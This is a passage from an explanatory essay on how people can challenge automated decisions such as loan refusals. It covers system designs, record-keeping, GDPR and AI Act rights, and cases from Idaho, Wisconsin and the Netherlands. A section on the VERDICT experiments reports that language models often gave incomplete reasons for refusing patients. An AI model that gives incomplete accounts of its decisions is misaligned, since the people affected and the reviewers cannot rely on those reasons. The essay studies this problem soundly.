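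It is harder to see how our bank would use such a system. A trial's requirements are a checklist, whereas the bank is trying to predict whether someone will repay. The bank could give the solver its weighted sum and the condition that the total must reach 1.61, and it would get a trace and a list of pivotal conditions. But the assumptions can cover only what the people who wrote the requirements thought of, so the hospital stay would appear only if somebody had written a condition about the cause of arrears. If the bank had such a condition, it could tell the applicant that it had assumed her arrears were not due to illness, and she could correct it.

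### Language models as deciders

A classifier has no input for most objections, but a language model can accept them without a list of permitted reasons. If the applicant gave it her letter and the hospital's, it would produce a new answer that discussed both. The bank would still need to know whether the reasons in the answer are the ones that produced it, and whether any change in the answer was due to the evidence.

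The VERDICT experiments test the stated reasons for a decision. A second model edited the records of patients whom a language model had refused, so that the stated reasons no longer applied. For example, if the refusal cited a low test result, the edited record would contain an acceptable one. Another model discarded faulty edits. The original system then decided again using the edited records and the same instructions.

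If the stated reasons had been complete, nearly all these refusals should have turned into acceptances. Among the systems that relied on a language model alone, the highest share that did was 65%, from GPT-4.1 with instructions to go through the criteria one by one. With GPT-5 the share was 60%. Simpler instructions for GPT-4.1 gave 49%, and explicitly asking for every change that would make the patient eligible raised this only to 58%. The lowest share was 27%, from an existing matching system that also ran on GPT-4.1.

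The stated reasons for these refusals weren't necessarily false, since the model may have left out others. But an incomplete explanation would affect an applicant in much the same way as a false one. If a bank's language model refused her and gave arrears as the reason, she could prove that the arrears were an error and be refused again for an unstated reason.

VERDICT's decisions flipped in 84% of cases when the researchers reran the whole system, including the language model that reads the record. When only the logic is rerun, the figure is 100% by construction. The comparison with other systems is less secure than it looks, because a clinician who checked some of the edits judged only seven of the 15 from VERDICT to be valid. Corrected for invalid edits, the estimates were 81% for VERDICT and 73% for the best competitor, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence that the other systems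 score low is stronger than the evidence that VERDICT beats the best of them.

Language models also had trouble applying a stated policy on missing information. When GPT-5 was not shown the policy, its decisions matched it in 63% to 70% of cases, depending on the instructions. Including the policy in the instructions made little difference (66% to 68%). Agreement rose to between 71% and 81% when the policy was applied to each criterion beforehand and the model only had to combine the results. Two patients with the same gap in their records could therefore get different decisions, even though the hospital had a rule for that gap.

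None of this shows whether a language model changes its answer for good reasons. The editing test measures how often the answer changes when it should, but a bank would also need to know how often it changes after irrelevant edits. Suppose a model reverses 65 of 100 refusals after an edit removes the stated reason. If it reverses only five after an irrelevant edit, such as a different street name, it is responding to the evidence, but if it reverses 60, most of the reversals are noise.

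If a system's output varies randomly between runs, rerunning a case after each complaint would favor people who keep complaining. The recruitment software that Privacy International tested gave the same CV different scores. Suppose a bank's language model would approve an applicant in 40% of runs, and the bank reruns her case whenever she complains. If she sends the same letter three times, her chance of at least one approval is $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%. The bank would then be revising its decision under pressure, without any new reason to do so.

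The bank could average many runs to remove this kind of luck, but the wording of the letter might still affect the decision. To test for this, the bank could submit the same facts several times, once politely, once with a threat to go to the newspapers, and once in clumsy English. If the model's answers changed with the wording, it would be responding to something other than the evidence. This test is much easier to run on a language model than on a loan officer, who would remember the first letter. Passing it would be a sensible condition for letting a language model review appeals.

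It is safer to have the language model read and something else decide, as VERDICT does. Several contributors to Leofante and colleagues' paper have proposed combining language models with argumentation in a similar way. A language model could turn our applicant's letter into the argument $h$ and suggest that it attacks $a$. The loan officer would check both steps against the letter, and the rule for accepting arguments would then determine the decision. The applicant could see how the bank had understood her, and object if it had misunderstood.

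### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

Whichever design the bank chooses, nobody can review a decision unless the bank kept a record of what went into it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its approach from English administrative law, under which judges generally examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. For example, a public body must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues don't propose holding private companies to the same legal standards, but they think examining the whole process would be useful anywhere.

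The approach suits our applicant's objections well. The bank never considered her hospital stay, which is relevant, and it used her postcode, which may be irrelevant. A reviewer could establish both points from the list of features and her file, without understanding how the model combines the features.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, each with its own records:

| Stage | What the bank might keep |
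|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted the system, what the system replaced, who assessed the risks |
| Model building | Which loans it used, which features it rejected and why, test results |
| Decision-making | The applicant's features and where they came from, the model version, the threshold that day, who acted on the score |
| Investigation | Complaints, audits, corrections and what it told people |

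They call it "unwitting opacity" when an organisation fails to record something because nobody realised it would matter. The five-to-one cost ratio could be lost this way. If somebody settled it in a meeting years ago and nobody took minutes, the bank can tell the applicant what her threshold was but not why.

Too much information can hide what matters as effectively as too little, and detailed records also create a privacy risk. A bank that files hospital letters, for example, holds medical data about its customers. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever has to judge them. A regulator and an applicant would need different extracts. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that a partial record can mislead by suggesting that a problem lies in the part of the process that was documented.

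Even good records don't always make it possible to repeat a decision exactly. A solver, like the bank's weighted sum, will reproduce its result if the version and the input are the same. But none of the language models that VERDICT used over the internet let users fix the random seed, and GPT-5 didn't let them reduce the randomness of its answers. A bank that uses such a model should keep the original output and the model's full input, because it may never get the same answer again.

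Records should also show what happened to an objection. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) offers a template that opens with a description of the current system. Each entry then states who gave feedback, what they said, which changes the developers considered, which one they chose and why, and what effect it had. Developers may change the model, rewrite the instructions to staff, or change who is responsible for a risk. After our applicant's challenge, for example, an entry might show that the bank considered a new feature for the cause of arrears, decided to have loan officers read hospital letters instead, and approved a certain number of extra loans as a result.

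The template is designed for feedback that developers asked for, and each entry begins with their reasons for asking. A bank would have to adapt it to record uninvited feedback from an applicant. Barker and colleagues collected three completed logs from practitioners in different industries. These logs suggest that developers can use the template, but not that using it makes them take the feedback seriously.

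### What the designs cost

Stating assumptions didn't make VERDICT less accurate, but a competing solver-based system did worse than methods that used only a language model. On the 363 pairs, it scored 0.700 with GPT-5-mini, against 0.776 for a language model alone, and 0.470 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.663 for the best language-only method. The paper attributes the difference to VERDICT's explicit handling of missing evidence. There are no comparable figures for the argumentation schemes, because Leofante et al. and Dignum et al. describe untested designs.

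VERDICT needs little computing. It makes about three language model calls per patient, compared with one or two for its competitors, and the solver takes a few milliseconds. With GPT-4.1, the 552 pairs took about 45 minutes. Most of the effort is human. Clinicians have to agree on policies for missing information, someone has to check the translations, and staff have to follow up the assumptions, which numbered 12 in the case of the man with the suspected clot.

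An argumentation system would need even more preparation, since people have to write down the norms and decide which arguments defeat which. A language model that decides alone needs the least preparation, but a reviewer can't rely on the reasons it gives and may have to reassess the whole case. Using one could still be reasonable for a small overdraft, where a loan officer can review the file in a few minutes.

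Keeping good records takes staff time at every stage, even for the many decisions that nobody will ever question. A bank can reduce this work by having its software log the features, model version and threshold automatically, so that staff write down only the choices and the reasons for them. The bank has to record all of this when it makes the decision, because if the applicant complains two years later and the model has since been replaced, it can't recover a threshold or a reason that nobody saved.

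## Legal rights to challenge an automated decision

The bank's records help the loan applicant only if she can see them and make somebody act on them, which depends largely on the law where she lives. Laws on automated decisions can grant four rights: to be told how a decision was made, to have wrong data corrected, to have a person hear the case, and to have the decision changed. The first three are common, but the laws below rarely specify when an organisation must change its decision.

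If she lives in the European Union, the main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An article in the National Law Review gives refusal of credit as an example. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) sets out three exceptions, which allow an organisation to automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank would probably rely on the contract exception. It must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

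The word "solely" excludes many decisions. If a loan officer weighs the file and makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the score heavily influenced her. The National Law Review article considers routine approval of a system's recommendation unlikely to count as human involvement, and advises businesses to check that the reviewer has the information, authority and ability to depart from it. Our applicant's loan officer only passes on the result, so the bank would struggle to argue that a human decided to refuse the loan.

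The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

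Our applicant's bank built its own model, so she doesn't face two companies that each blame the other for the decision. She could still use the court's reasoning if the bank claimed that its officers make the decisions. If a score below the threshold almost always leads to refusal, the score in effect determines the outcome. The bank would have a better answer if its officers regularly approved people below the threshold.

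### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software suspend drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

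According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought a collective complaint for more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million euros in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

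The authority found that Uber committed two violations between 2018 and 2022, by making significant decisions with no human involvement and by not telling drivers enough about them. The finding doesn't depend on whether Uber used a learned model, because Article 22 covers any automated processing, including a simple rule about average ratings.

Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reported for Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that the fraud flags covered drivers who seemed to take needless detours or accept trips they didn't mean to complete. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out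 everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. Uber told Nairametrics (*Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026) that it had ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

The two sides therefore disagree about the factual question of whether a person decided on the permanent deactivations, and about the legal question of whether a short suspension is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The authority seems to have the better argument on the legal question, since someone who drives for a living can lose a week's rent money in a brief suspension.

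The authority set the fine as a share of Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of the 44.5 billion euros Uber took in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and its appeals against the two earlier fines are also still open.

None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. So even if the fine is upheld on appeal, a driver who lost his income in 2019 will need a separate case to recover any of it.

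### Proposals to change Article 22

The fine is based on a provision that the EU may rewrite. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also let organisations automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Our applicant can currently argue that the bank doesn't need to automate because it has loan officers, but the change would remove that argument.

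Member states were less keen on changing the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft specified in a recital that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

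The Council of the EU settled its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two agree on a text.

### Being told how the decision came about

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their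 data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

That last suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weakness that Huang and Grote identified, since the agency can choose which difference to mention. The court also held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

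Under draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, someone who asks for a personal explanation should receive the data used as factors, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and an account of how the data led to the decision. Our applicant would see the income the bank had recorded and the deductions for her arrears and postcode, so she would spot the swapped digits. The bank would normally have a month to reply, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

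The draft mentions a Finnish man whose loan application was rejected automatically. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could then object to the grounds of the decision, like Kenji in Huang and Grote's hiring example, but few lenders would volunteer that kind of explanation.

Under the draft, an organisation may shorten an explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system, but it may never refuse to explain. It must identify a concrete risk, say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain.

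### Opaque models and language models

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*, the draft sorts models into three classes by how easily people can explain them: models that people can follow, such as small decision trees; models that become clearer with techniques such as counterfactual explanations; and opaque models, such as large neural networks. Our bank's weighted sum belongs to the first class.

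The authority thinks that no current technique explains opaque models well enough. Before an organisation uses such a model for automated decisions, it must therefore work out whether it will be able to explain those decisions. If it can't, its two obvious options under the draft are to use a simpler model or to have a person make the decisions.

The draft also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model why it decided as it did, on the grounds that a language model can't examine its own parameters or training. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model produced it.

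This reason is too broad, since it would also rule out a loan officer's account of her own decision. A better reason is that language models often gave incomplete explanations for refusing patients in the experiments with VERDICT, the system for matching patients to trials. The authority could test for this defect, and a future model might pass the test.

The guidance isn't law, and courts may read the GDPR differently. In the notice for a May 2026 workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority announced that it would publish a final version later that year.

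### Whether people can demand evidence of rival models

Suppose 38 of 100 equally good models would have approved an applicant. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, existing EU law arguably already entitles her to know this. They point out that the GDPR doesn't restrict explanations to the methods used by researchers in explainable AI, so an explanation could include any evidence that helps her understand the decision. In their view, that includes how uncertain the prediction about her was, which the split among the models shows. They also rely on Recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors.

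There are good arguments against this reading. A recital helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create duties by itself. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles people to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to their data, and the bank applied only one model to hers. Hogan Lovells' summary of the Dutch draft's requirements for a personal explanation doesn't mention rival models. And if the bank never trained any, it has none to disclose. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models would be demanding, especially if each had to meet strict fairness standards. They reply, as they do about trade secrets, that the right to contest may otherwise mean nothing.

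That reply is more a reason to change the law than evidence of what it already requires. Her claim would be much stronger if the bank had run several models on her application, for example to average them, and kept the results. The Dutch draft treats scores that an algorithm produces about someone as personal data that the person can request, so she could then request the 100 estimates whether or not they count as part of an explanation.

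Freiesleben and colleagues also interpret the GDPR as granting what-if access and a right to submit facts that the model has no feature for. They base the right to submit facts on the right to express a point of view. The text supports this right much more firmly than it supports what-if access, since a right to express a view would be odd if it excluded facts the bank hadn't already recorded.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

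Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides its own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list.

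Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. If a loan officer really weighed an applicant's score before refusing her, Article 22 of the GDPR would not help her, but Article 86 might. It gives her a right only to an explanation, not to a hearing or a new decision.

She may also have to wait. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems like the bank's to 2 December 2027, in changes that received the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is debatable whether the delay also applies to Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

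From that date, deployers will also have to assign people to oversee these systems. The National Law Review article stresses that these people must be able to understand and question the output, and disregard or reverse it.

### Having data corrected

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. It applies no matter how the bank reached its decision. The applicant could use it to change her recorded income to 3,200 euros, or to remove an instalment plan that she had paid off.

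The article also lets people complete data that is accurate but incomplete, by adding a statement if necessary. She could require the bank to record, next to her arrears, that she had spent six weeks in hospital. Any loan officer who opened the file would see the note, but the model would still subtract 0.6.

Correcting the applicant's income record doesn't automatically reopen the refusal. She would have to ask for a new decision, either under Article 22 or by applying again. With the correct figure she would qualify under the bank's own rule, so the bank would find it hard to justify leaving the refusal in place.

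### Being heard by a person

For an ordinary loan, the most useful European law may be the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can obtain an explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She has these rights even if a loan officer was also involved, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

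These rights are of little use to people who don't know about them. In April 2026 the authority published a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, in which nearly two in five didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made automation easier. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that an organisation can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to automate a significant decision, where EU law still requires a contract, legal authority or consent. The organisation must inform people about such decisions and let them contest the result, with access to human review. The law firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain. The Act also defines a solely automated decision, which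 the GDPR leaves vague, as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

A British applicant would therefore have less chance of stopping the bank from automating its decisions, but she would have much the same right to challenge the bank's refusal, which matters more for her purposes.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from January 2027 to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A human is involved only if that person:

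- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Our loan officer would fail the third condition and perhaps the first. An officer who had full authority but had to approve 300 refusals in a morning would fail the second. That failure is harder to prove from outside, because the record can look the same whether the officer glanced at a case or analysed it.

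If nobody meets these conditions, the business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision. It can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to use the output, considers what the person submits and can overturn the decision. An appeal suits someone in our applicant's position better, because she can submit the hospital letter after the decision, when opting out would no longer help.

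California's new rules would probably not help a person denied a bank loan. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a lender collects about an applicant. The new rules offer more to a rejected job applicant, while borrowers depend mainly on older federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles borrowers to the principal reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them dispute errors in a credit agency's file. Neither act gives them a right to have a loan officer reconsider the decision.

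Colorado's SB 26-189 provides for human review of adverse decisions only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that an hour of an officer's time costs more than a small overdraft will ever earn. The argument is much weaker for a mortgage, but the wording encourages lenders to make it, and the applicant cannot see the figures she would need to answer it. A federal court order on enforcement makes it even less certain what she could obtain in practice.

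Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people similar rights to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest automated decisions, according to Nairametrics. PPC Land reports that Kenya's regulator adopted a structure in 2026 that sends challenges to a person with authority to reverse the outcome.

### Having the decision changed

What the applicant could obtain in Europe depends on whether anyone at the bank really decided her case.

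| Law | If the score decided | If a loan officer decided |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation, correction, human intervention, right to contest | Access to her data, correction |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation, hearing, review | The same, if the model was involved |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role | The same |
| UK law | Information, correction, human review, right to contest | Access to her data, correction |

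The rights to contest a decision and to have it reviewed bring an applicant's case before a reviewer, but the laws don't specify what the reviewer must find before reversing a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues quote Kaminski and Urban's remark that the GDPR leaves the right to contest "barely articulated". The Dutch data protection authority came closest to filling the gap in a 2025 consultation on human intervention. PPC Land reports that under its draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted. This is nearly the standard of revisability, though "warranted" still needs a definition.

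The bank's own rule determines how correcting the income error affects the decision, because the corrected total is above the rule's cutoff. The hospital stay is harder, partly because Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them in the public interest. The bank therefore couldn't simply give the letter to a language model. The Consumer Credit Directive goes further and bars the use of health data in assessing creditworthiness.

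That rule protects people whose illness would count against them, but a cautious bank might cite it as a reason not to read a letter that would help her. She could leave out the medical details and prove, for example, that her income stopped for six weeks and then resumed. The bank can consider that because it concerns her finances.

Her objection to the postcode falls under a different branch of law. If mainly one ethnic group lives in the areas that lose 0.3, she could claim indirect discrimination under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, and the bank would have to show that using postcodes is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. If the areas are merely poor, the directive doesn't help her.

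Her legal position is weakest if she accepts her estimated chance of repaying but thinks the bank should lend to people with an 80% chance. She can ask how the threshold affected her and tell a reviewer that it is too strict. But none of these laws gives her a right to a different threshold, and a reviewer who applies the bank's policy correctly complies with them.

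## What happens when people challenge automated decisions

A challenge can fail long before anybody considers whether it is right. Stewart, who proposed letting rejected applicants query the model that refused them, lists five points of failure:

1. The organisation doesn't say why it made the decision.
2. It gives a reason, but the person can't check it.
3. The person has evidence but nowhere to take it.
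4. There is an appeal, but nobody has said what it takes to win one.
5. The person wins and nothing changes.

Our loan applicant would be stopped at the second point if the bank told her about her arrears but hid the income it had recorded for her. If the bank admitted swapping the digits but still wouldn't reopen her case, she would get as far as the fifth.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries, and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant getting the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access usually meant seeing only outputs or general patterns.

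| Evidence obtained | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some evidence won 101 of their 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 for challengers without any. In the one successful case without evidence, California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, although the challengers had proved nothing about the system.

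Evidence didn't help where the law gave people no claim. Challengers lost eight cases in which they had evidence. In six of those, they had examined a platform's algorithms in detail but lost because Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Stewart doesn't claim that access to evidence caused the victories. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and people who never found a lawyer don't appear in the data. The group without evidence is tiny. One researcher coded every case, then recoded 50 two weeks later and reached the same judgement about evidence in 47. This tests the coder's consistency, but a second coder might still have disagreed. Some small counts also differ between the paper's text and its tables.

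The coding rules are also a problem because they make partial access partly a measure of how strong the challenge was. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, for example that a system penalised applicants over 50. People who can say exactly what is wrong with a system tend to have stronger grounds for challenging it.

The definition of winning is also broad. It includes a settlement of $50,000 or a regulator's formal finding, even if nobody changed the original decision, so the Dutch fine on Uber would qualify. The figures therefore don't show how often people like our applicant get their loan.

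### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for support that lets them live at home instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare cut many of these budgets, by as much as 42% according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The department called its reasons trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the participants. The participants sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

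The formula turned out to resemble our bank's weighted sum. An assessor visited each participant and filled in a form about how much help the person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, and software used the answers to calculate a budget in dollars. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes a participant called K.C., whose budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

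The lawsuit also revealed how the department had fitted the formula. The department began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Another 643 had an identity number that matched nothing in its systems, and one record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. One region of the state had too few of them.

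The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. The judge replied that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones too. This seems right, because a large sample doesn't help if the missing records differ from the others. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants inadequate budgets. Nobody had checked the actual number, and the department had not recalibrated the formula every year, although it knew it should.

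No participant could have discovered any of this from a budget letter. K.C. could have confirmed her age, her living situation and every box on the form without learning that the dollar amounts came from a fifth of the records.

Human reviewers had once corrected some of the damage through a procedure called reconsideration, in which they checked the formula's figure. 62% of these reviews ended in a higher budget. That rate can't be applied to all budgets, since people who were content with theirs had little reason to ask for a review. But the department abolished the procedure, leaving only much weaker ways to challenge a budget. A manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, and no statute or regulation defined that phrase. Participants who lost didn't learn why. They could take their support plan to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no authority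 to change the budget.

Participants could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities, but they couldn't use it at a hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Many needed help to appeal. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. The department paid nobody specifically to help with these appeals, and a manager said she wasn't aware of anything the department did to make sure that people without family or a willing volunteer got their appeals filed.

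The judge ruled in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. He told the department to plan improvements and regular tests, define "health and safety", and give reasons. It also had to let participants use the booklet as evidence and make sure each had someone competent to help.

The two sides then settled. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until a new system is ready, and the state trains and pays people to help with appeals. The settlement protects about 3,600 people, including those who never complained.

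Idaho has struggled to replace the formula. The parties hoped to have a new one by 2019, and the department later missed a court deadline of June 2022. The department had chosen an assessment whose publisher refused to make the manual public. In August 2023 the judge ruled that Idaho couldn't use the assessment to set budgets while withholding the manual from participants, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then stopped working with the state, and the department had to start again.

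In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge held the department in contempt but called the decision a close call because the department had made serious efforts. He ordered it to pay one year of the participants' legal fees for monitoring the settlement. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements to reform whole departments.

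The legislature has meanwhile cut what the state pays the companies that provide the support. States Newsroom's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that some lawmakers defended the cut by saying that earlier pay rises were partly meant for a new budget tool that never arrived. One provider warned that the cut would force some companies to close. A participant could therefore lose the people who support her even if she keeps her budget.

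### A score the defendant could not examine

In *State v. Loomis*, also decided in 2016, Eric Loomis challenged a prison sentence that a Wisconsin judge had imposed after seeing a report from COMPAS, the American tool that predicts re-arrest. Loomis could not examine how COMPAS weighed its inputs because its developer treated that as a trade secret. He argued that this denied him due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim.

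The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record used in his score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. It did require written warnings about the tool's limits and said a score must not determine a sentence. But as Stewart points out, Loomis had no access to the weights and couldn't compare his treatment with that of similar defendants.

Checking the inputs would have been enough to find a mistake like our applicant's swapped digits, but not the faults in Idaho, which lay in other people's records. If COMPAS had similar faults, Loomis had no way to find out.

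The two cases differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the different results to evidence alone. Idaho's formula set the budget directly, whereas a judge chose Loomis's sentence and said that other factors supported it. Even proof that the score was wrong might therefore not have shortened his sentence.

### Why Dutch parents' objections failed

The Dutch state pays part of many families' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax administration began using a risk model to select claims for closer checks. According to the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. One was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory.

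According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the administration suspended payments to parents with high scores, and an official investigated them without being able to see which information had produced the score. Officials asked parents for more evidence but often wouldn't say what was missing or wrong. Parents could object, but the inquiry found that the administration handled objections slowly and not independently of the person who had made the first decision.

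Even parents who understood the problem usually lost, because the administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance if they had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution. A mother who received 10,000 euros and fell 200 euros short on her contribution would owe the entire 10,000, although she had already spent it on childcare.

The legislation didn't explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could reduce the allowance instead and should assess each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading was arguable. The administration chose the strict reading and defended it in court. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the administration appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which took its side, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Officials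 then told a minister that the court had left no legal alternative. The Council of State changed its interpretation only in October 2019, and its chairman later apologised to parents for taking "a strict line for too long", as DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reports.

The model was only part of this affair, which people often cite as a failure of AI. It helped decide, in a discriminatory way, whom officials checked. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare agency. Once a check had found an error, the parent's risk score did not affect the penalty, so a mother who owed 10,000 euros would have owed the same amount even with a perfect explanation of her score.

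She needed somebody with the authority to depart from the rule. In 2004, the Council of State's advisory department had recommended a hardship clause, but the government rejected it. The government thought that the administration had to work like a machine to process so many payments, and that exceptions would get in the way.

Between 2012 and 2019, officials also labelled about 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence, which stopped them from arranging affordable repayments. The Venice Commission reports that 94% of these labels were unjustified. In some cases there was no clear evidence or properly recorded reason, and in others nobody had told the parents the grounds, so they had nothing specific to dispute.

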